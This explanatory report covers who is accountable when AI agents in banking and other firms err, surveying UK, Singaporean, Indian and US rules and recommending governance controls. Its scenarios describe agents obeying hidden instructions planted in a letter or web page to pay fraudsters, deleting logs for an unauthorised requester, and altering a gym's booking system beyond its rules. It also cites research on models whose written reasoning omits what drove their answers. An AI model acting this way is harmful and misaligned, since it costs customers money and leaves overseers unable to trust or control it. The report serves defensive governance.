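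HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some firms considered it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, but that the FCA thought it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand it. In July the Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board, left the regime as it was. But it warned that the regime would come under more pressure as AI moved from assisting people to acting for them, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

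The FCA then published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, in *AI in financial services* (2026). It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it. Their staff had no clear way to escalate problems, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA will expect a firm to be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it, but the publication creates no new requirements, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes.

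Guidance on agents followed on 24 November. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplies it, and they must take reasonable steps to understand its risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Penalties for breaking the rules include fines and bans on individuals.

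The FCA has therefore met the committee's deadline and told managers what they need to understand, but how deeply they must understand it depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is sensible because a rule written for today's agents would soon be out of date, but a manager may not learn whether she understood enough until she is under investigation. The question has been less urgent for most firms so far. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

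The FCA also said in October that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses. Near-miss reports could be especially useful in the invoice case. If another bank had noticed the new model misreading decimal points before any money left, the FCA could have warned the model's other users.

### Singapore, India and the United States

Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI that names the people accountable, and must consider each system's autonomy when assessing risk, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. An institution that cannot reduce the risks of a supplier's AI to an acceptable level should consider limiting,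 suspending or replacing it.

The inventory and risk assessment duties take effect in October 2027, and the duties on rigorous testing and human control follow a year later. Some institutions may therefore know who is accountable for an agent a year before they have to test it thoroughly. The central bank will also consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

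A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India proposed a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) in August 2025. Its 26 recommendations include strong governance of autonomous systems and human oversight of their riskier uses. They are advice to the central bank and the industry and are not binding in themselves. Under the proposals, firms would remain liable for customers' losses, but supervisors would treat a first mistake leniently if the firm had safeguards such as audits and incident reporting. This leniency would not extend to repeated breaches or gross negligence.

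This could encourage firms to report mistakes early. But an agent can repeat a single fault across 100 accounts before anyone notices, and it is unclear whether that would count as one mistake or 100. The number of customers harmed seems a better guide to how lenient a supervisor should be.

American banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. They expect the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase American Banker quotes from the joint bulletin. The agencies have promised to ask for information on AI models, according to the consultancy Protiviti.

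| Country | Form of the rules | Agents | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Existing binding rules, with new guidance | Covered | The firm and its named senior managers |
| Singapore | Guidelines, in force from October 2027 | Covered, with more guidance possible | The firm, its board and the people named in its inventory |
| India | Committee recommendations | Covered | The firm, with leniency for some first mistakes |
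| US | Guidance on model risk | Excluded | The firm, under its general duties |

Although the American guidance excludes agents, they are still subject to supervision because banks must operate safely and soundly. An examiner who found that an agent had made 100 mistaken payments could demand changes. But the guidance offers little help to a manager deciding beforehand how often to retest an agent, because it covers a simple credit-scoring formula but not the agent that uses it.

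### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

American regulators do have a much stricter rule for firms that send orders to stock exchanges. The market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken. The broker itself must control these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

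In July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was preparing its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when to stop, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

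From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused flag activated the old function on the eighth server. The function sent orders continuously because it received no signal that they had already been filled.

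Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. This made things worse, because the same flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Over about 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

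Knight's positions were more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that held them, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Staff had a screen that showed the positions building up, but it did not generate automatic alerts, so someone had to notice them. Knight also had no written instructions for what to do when its own router failed.

Within days, Knight needed $400 million from a group of investors, who took most of the company, and a rival merged with it the following year. In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also found that the chief executive's 2012 certification did not meet the rule's requirements, but it charged no individual.

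Knight's fine was less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much bigger reason to test their software. Knight bore the loss because it was trading with its own money. A bank whose agent misplaces customers' money may lose nothing until a court or regulator makes it pay.

Knight's router followed fixed instructions and did not plan, so the case does not show how hard an agent is to predict. But the missing controls would have worked on an agent too, because an automatic limit blocks orders at $2 million regardless of why the software keeps buying. Under a regime like the UK's, investigators could also have asked a named manager why nobody had to check the technician's work, which seems fairer than asking why the technician missed one server out of eight.

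### Who decides when a lender follows a score

A person may still sign a decision that software has effectively made. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, saying the details were a trade secret.

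European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards, including the right to contest the decision and have a person intervene. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because it produced a number and the lender decided.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anyone.

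The ruling sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. The referring court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. That alone does not prove that nobody considered the applications, since an accurate score and a careful loan officer should often agree. A better test would be to show officers the same 40 files twice, first with low scores and then with high ones. The score determines the outcome if 36 refusals turn into approvals, but the officers are making the decisions if only four do.

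The same test could apply to an agent that gathers documents, scores the applicant and drafts a refusal for an officer to sign. If the officer rarely departs from the draft, the company that produces the score may have duties to the applicant alongside the bank. This is better than making only the bank answerable, because the applicant can question the company that knows how the score works. But the ruling concerns rights over personal data, and does not make SCHUFA liable for every wrong refusal.

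### Giving reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an automated system actually applied to their data. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

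Under European consumer credit rules that apply from November 2026, borrowers assessed automatically can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring, which lawmakers have postponed until December 2027, will add to these rights.

A useful reason identifies what would have changed the outcome. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant has 560. A missed payment lowered her score by 70 points and a recent change of address lowered it by 15. She would have scored 630 and got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment, but staying at her old address would only have raised her score to 575. The lender should therefore tell her about the missed payment.

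With an agent, a refusal may result from a step before the calculation. If the agent never requested payslips from an applicant's second job, it may refuse her for having too little income even though the figures it collected are correct. Her real complaint is that it did not request those payslips. An officer who reviews only the calculation will repeat the mistake, so a proper review has to include which information the agent chose to request.

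### When the customer's own agent pays

A customer may use an agent from a technology company instead of one the bank has chosen and controls, and the bank may not recognise it. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on the day the FCA published its guidance on agents. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance and make purchases.

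Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, asked in November, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" He advised people not to give agents their passwords, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*. A bank that sees only a correct password cannot tell whether the customer or her agent is using it, or what she asked the agent to do.

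Under British payment rules, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if the customer acted fraudulently, and sometimes if she was grossly negligent with her security details. The bank must prove that she consented to the payment, and a record that her password was used is not necessarily enough. If a customer tells her AI agent to renew her car insurance for no more than £600, her right to a refund under these rules depends first on whether she consented to the payment the agent made.

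| What the agent does | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| Pays £560 for a poor policy | The customer, unless she cancels in time |
| Pays £960 although the bank has a record of the £600 limit | The bank |
| Pays £960 with the customer's password, and the bank knows of no limit | Unclear |
| Pays £600 to a fraudster because of hidden instructions on a web page | Unclear |

When the agent uses her password to pay £960, the bank will say that she let the agent appear to act for her, much as if she had lent her card to a careless assistant. She will say that she consented to only £600. The bank has the better argument if its terms forbid sharing passwords and it warned her clearly. Her case is stronger if the bank invited customers to connect their agents.

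The fraud case exposes a gap in rules written for people. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. But the rules cover deceived customers, and here the fraudster deceived only the agent. The customer might instead claim that she never authorised the payment, which would be true in the ordinary sense of the word.

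American law has a similar difficulty. A consumer who gives another person access to her account is generally responsible for the transfers that person makes until she tells the bank to stop them. The rules define a person as a human being or an organisation, so software does not qualify. If a court treats an AI agent's transfers as made by the company that runs the agent, the consumer bears the loss; otherwise, the bank may have to refund her.

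Making the bank refund every mistake would protect customers, but banks would probably respond by blocking agents. The FCA already asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs and what liabilities they would take on, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. But if customers bore every loss, banks would have little reason to check an agent's authority.

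A better arrangement would let the bank see the customer's limits before it pays. Singapore plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would show a bank which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents and what the agent may do, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the UK has not yet defined an agent's identity, and the Mills Review raised the concern that competing private standards would not work together.

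With such a record, the bank could reject the £960 payment and would have little excuse for making it. The record would not help if the customer had only asked for good insurance at a fair price. The bank could reduce that risk by asking her to confirm any unusually large payment, but if it asks too often, she will start approving payments without reading the requests.

The agent's provider should bear some of the cost too. British law already provides for this when an authorised company starts a payment from a customer's bank account. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and the company must then compensate the bank if the company was at fault. The FCA says that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation. If an agent's provider falls under these rules, the customer can get her money back from her bank without first proving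 which company made the mistake.

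## What an organisation must put in place before an agent acts

Whichever company pays for an agent's mistake, an investigator first has to find out what the agent did and who allowed it to. That is possible only if the organisation made the right arrangements before the agent started work.

The most detailed advice on those arrangements comes from two government documents. IMDA, the authority that oversees Singapore's digital and media industries, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

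Both documents are guidance. Companies do not have to follow Singapore's framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The cyber agencies describe their advice as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Still, an organisation that ignored both documents would find it harder to argue after an accident that it had taken reasonable steps.

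The OECD has so far contributed less to the practical details. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares definitions of agents and reports how widely organisations use them. The OECD's working group of government officials formed because its members think agents are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. This explains why controls are needed, but not what they should be.

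Neither government document contains exactly the following list, but together they support eight conditions:

1. A named owner can change or suspend the agent.
2. A written grant of authority sets out what the agent may do.
3. The agent's permissions are no wider than its task.
4. A person approves actions with serious or irreversible consequences.
5. The agent has its own identity in the logs.
6. An outsider can reconstruct a decision from the records.
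7. The organisation has tested how to stop the agent and reverse its actions.
8. Someone reviews the arrangements after an incident.

### The owner and the grant of authority

IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only a human is good enough for accountability, because a supervising agent cannot answer for anything and everyone in a department may think that a colleague is in charge.

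The owner also needs the power to suspend the agent. PwC Singapore has a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for using it responsibly, while a separate technical team builds it and manages changes to the model. This division is sensible, but an owner who had to persuade the technical team before suspending the agents would be accountable for something she did not control. She should be able to suspend them first and discuss it afterwards, and a deputy should have the same power when she is away.

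The grant of authority shows everyone, including a later investigator, what the owner agreed to. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, issues a new grant for each run of its payroll agent. Before the monthly payroll, the human resources director signs a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. This is the company's own description, and IMDA reports no independent test of the system.

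The total limit is total base salaries plus a margin. If salaries come to £500,000 and the director allows a 5 per cent margin, the agent cannot transfer more than £525,000. It could still pay one employee £20,000 too much, so the grant should also limit individual payments.

An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and that any authority it passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Without that record, an investigator may not be able to trace a payment made by the fourth agent in a chain back to the person who signed the original grant.

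### Permissions and approvals

The grant sets out what the agent is authorised to do, but the agent's permissions determine what the software lets it do, and the two can easily differ. IMDA therefore prefers access controls to written instructions, since an agent can misread an instruction not to use a tool but cannot use one that the system blocks.

An agent's permissions should also depend on who is asking. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file on a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which the employee had no permission to delete. Engineers call this a "confused deputy", because someone with little authority uses an agent with more. To prevent it, the system has to check the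 requester's authority at each request, not only when the agent starts up.

Both documents call for a person to approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and the cyber agencies add that people, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Army Cyber Command's board makes that kind of decision for its agents. Dayos, a company that automates office work, made it for its own IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

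| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act alone, with a reviewer checking a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

Dayos treats password resets as completely reversible, which is only partly true. If the agent gives a new password to an impostor, the company can change it again, but the impostor still knows what was in the emails he read. Two weeks is also a long time before a reviewer might notice. Organisations should judge reversibility by the worst that could follow from an action, not by whether someone can change the setting back.

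Organisations should also consider people who never chose to use the agent. In August 2026 Australian media reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. Most organisations would probably rate booking a gym class as low-risk, at least for the person making the booking.

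IMDA advises that the system should refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. It also suggests recording how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since people who approve very quickly or approve nearly everything may have stopped reading the proposals. Including a few deliberately bad proposals, like the unsuitable targets planted in a military exercise, would show whether approvers are still reading them.

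### Identity, records and stopping

Each agent should have its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. IMDA wants the log to show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The cyber agencies want organisations to keep a central register of agents, regularly check it against the agents actually running, and block any agent that is not in it. Otherwise, an agent set up for a trial may still be running a year after the person who set it up has left.

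An organisation must keep records that let an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer's lawyer, work out what happened without relying on the people who ran the agent. The records therefore need to include the information the agent read, the rule it applied, the model version and any human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs, and that a person review every request to delete one. They also acknowledge that recording everything can make the useful parts hard to find, because agents produce long and repetitive text.

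Jenkins and colleagues also point out that the detailed logs needed to hold an agent to account can become a form of surveillance. For example, a customer's letter asking for a refund may explain that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. The researchers suggest giving people different levels of access, so that an auditor could check the amounts and rules without opening the letter, and keeping routine conversations and evidence of incidents for different lengths of time.

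Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause errors. If it has paid a refund but not yet marked the request as closed, the clerk who takes over may pay the refund again. The cyber agencies recommend testing incident procedures and keeping an earlier version of the system to return to. Restoring that version does not recover money the agent has already paid out, so the organisation needs a separate plan for reversing the agent's actions. It also needs staff who can still do the work by hand, a skill that IMDA warns may fade.

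The cyber agencies recommend incident review methods that look for causes across the whole system, since the faulty part may be only one cause. If an agent misread a document, the reviewers should also ask why the limits allowed the resulting action and why nobody noticed. IMDA would require a new review after a change of model or tools, unusual behaviour or a change in the rules. The reviewers need the power to narrow the agent's authority, or the same mistake can happen again.

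### Where the two documents differ

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners differ most from IMDA on which tasks an agent should be given. The Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA asks organisations to reduce the risk and then decide whether they can tolerate what remains. Its examples include the payroll agent and a system that drafts reports on the source of private banking clients' wealth, although people check and approve those reports.

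On the stricter view, a bank probably should not let an agent pay refunds, because even a small refund involves financial records. The cyber agencies' caution is reasonable while methods of testing agents are immature. But banks that use agents anyway need advice on how to do so safely, and IMDA provides more of it. A low payment limit can keep the financial risk small, but it does not protect the customer's data, so the bank has to restrict access to that separately.

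The documents also emphasise different safeguards. IMDA pays more attention to approvers who get tired or trust the agent too much. For high-stakes actions, the cyber agencies want several agents to agree before a person approves. This gives less protection than it appears to if all the agents use the same model and so fail together.

### A refund agent for a bank

Suppose a bank wants an agent to refund fees that the bank charged by mistake, such as an overdraft fee after the bank delayed a customer's salary. The bank normally refunds about £10,000 a day. Before the agent starts, the bank settles the following.

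| Condition | The bank's decision |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of refunds, or her deputy when she is away |
| Permitted actions | Read the requesting customer's fee and payment records, refund a fee to the account that paid it, and write to the customer |
| Money limits | £100 for one refund, £200 per customer per month and £20,000 a day in total |
| Cases that go to a person | Larger refunds, signs of fraud and any refusal that the customer disputes |
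| Expiry | After three months, or when the provider changes the model |
| If it fails | The duty manager suspends it and calls the owner, who calls the provider and the bank's compliance officer |

The bank's payment system enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent misapplies its instructions. At worst, the agent could make 200 wrong refunds of £100 in a day before the system stopped it. Over a three-day weekend with nobody watching, the bank could lose £60,000. An alert to the duty manager when refunds reach £15,000 would usually catch the problem on the first day.

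A customer then asks for the return of two £35 fees. The log entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted | Refund agent 7, model version 4.2 |
| For whom | The customer who made request 58213 |
| Authority | Grant 12, signed by the head of refunds |
| Information read | Two overdraft fees of £35, the record of a delayed salary payment and version 9 of the fee policy |
| Action | Refunded £70 to the account that paid the fees |
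| Limits checked | £70 for this refund, £70 for this customer this month, £6,240 for the day |
| Human approval | Not required |

An auditor who has never met the staff could use this entry and the fee policy to check whether £70 was right. If the customer had asked for £240, a clerk would have seen the fee records and the agent's recommendation, and the log would include the clerk's name and decision.

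The money limits do not catch wrong refusals, and many customers will not dispute one, so the head of refunds should also have someone check a random sample of refusals.

### The same agent with an employee's login

Now suppose the IT department saves a month's work by connecting the agent through the login of Daniel, a refunds clerk. Daniel can refund up to £2,000 at a time and change the account that a refund goes to. A fraudster sends the bank a letter containing hidden instructions. The agent reads it and sends 20 refunds of £1,500 each to the fraudster's accounts.

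The bank has lost £30,000 through 20 refunds that the log attributes to Daniel. He also made 40 genuine refunds that day, so investigators cannot tell from the log which of the 60 were his. He may become the main suspect for something he did not do. If he had stolen the money himself, he could have blamed the agent.

When the agent has no identity of its own, the other conditions fail too. The refund agent had a £100 limit, but it was using Daniel's login, so the payment system applied his £2,000 limit. The grant of authority is still on file, but it no longer describes any running system. To stop the agent quickly, the duty manager has to close Daniel's login, which also stops Daniel from helping waiting customers.

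Investigators might still tell the two apart using network records or the provider's record of when the model was running. But the bank would have to ask another company for some of that evidence, and the company may not have kept it.

If the agent had had its own identity and permissions, it might still have obeyed the letter, but the payment system would have blocked the refunds. The log would also have led investigators to the request that contained the letter. A log that records only the agent's name is not enough. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the agent did approve the payments. Investigators would need a record of what prompted each approval to trace the payments to the tool.

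### Whether documents can replace oversight

A signed grant, a register and detailed logs do not by themselves remove a bank's need to watch its agent. The £100 limit works when nobody is watching, but only because the payment system enforces it. If an engineer removed the limit from that system, the agent could exceed £100 even though the bank still had a document describing the limit.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight requires documents, explanations and audit trails, but also somebody who can step in. Without that person, the bank could use its log of the £30,000 fraud only to describe the loss afterwards.

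They also note that documents go out of date even for ordinary software. Engineers complain of missing and obsolete documentation, and studies of code repositories have found descriptions that no longer match the programs. Suppose the bank raises the refund limit to £250 for a busy December and nobody updates the grant. In February, an auditor who reads only the grant will believe the limit is still £100.

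The bank can find such errors with simple tests. The compliance officer could submit a request for £101 and see whether it reaches a person. She could time how long the duty manager takes to suspend the agent when asked without warning on a Sunday. She could also give five log entries to someone from another department and ask them to explain each refund. If that person cannot explain a refund from the log, a regulator probably could not either.

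### What an agent's explanation is worth

An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, even if asking for one seems the quickest way to investigate. Training rewards reasons that people find convincing, whether or not those reasons led to the action. If a fraudster's hidden instructions still affect the agent, they may also affect its explanation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. IMDA warns that this reasoning may not be a faithful account either, and cites Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an investigator should not assume that their written reasoning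 is more faithful.

An agent's reasoning can still suggest what to investigate. In a trial by Google and three Singapore government bodies, an agent that filled in social assistance applications often included unnecessary personal details. Its written reasoning indicated that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received. The testers could then try more specific instructions and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

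An investigator at the bank could test an explanation in a similar way. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and explains that the fee was correct. The investigator reruns the case many times with the original postcode and many times with only the postcode changed, because an agent may act differently on identical requests. If the agent refuses 80 times in 100 with the original postcode and 30 times in 100 with the new one, the fee cannot be the whole reason. The investigator can run this test only if the bank has kept the version of the model the agent used and the information it read.

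### How many organisations are ready

Surveys suggest that many organisations use agents without adequate controls, but they mostly ask about governance in general, and organisations rate themselves.

A research centre at Drexel University's business school surveyed more than 500 data professionals. Anandarajan (2026), in *Companies are already using agentic AI to make decisions*, reports that 41 per cent of organisations used agents in their daily operations, but only 27 per cent thought their governance was mature enough to manage them. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 14 per cent were using agents daily without governance they considered mature, or about a third of those using agents.

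Several other surveys come from companies that could profit from the gap. BCG (2025), which advises companies on AI, and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 2,102 executives and found that few organisations had developed the management frameworks they needed for agents. IQPC, which runs business conferences, reports that 33 per cent of organisations providing shared business services relied on informal practices to govern agents, and another 22 per cent had no appropriate structures. Forrester, which sells research to businesses, concluded that most organisations were far from ready to run agents at scale, according to iTnews' *State of Data & AI 2026* (2026), a feature sponsored by the technology company Penguin Solutions.

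These surveys agree on the general problem, and Drexel has less obvious reason than a consultancy to exaggerate it. But the figures don't measure how many organisations meet any of the eight conditions. A manager may rate her company's governance as mature because it has a long policy, or as immature because she knows enough about the risks to worry. It would be more informative to ask for the name of each agent's owner and when someone last practised switching it off.
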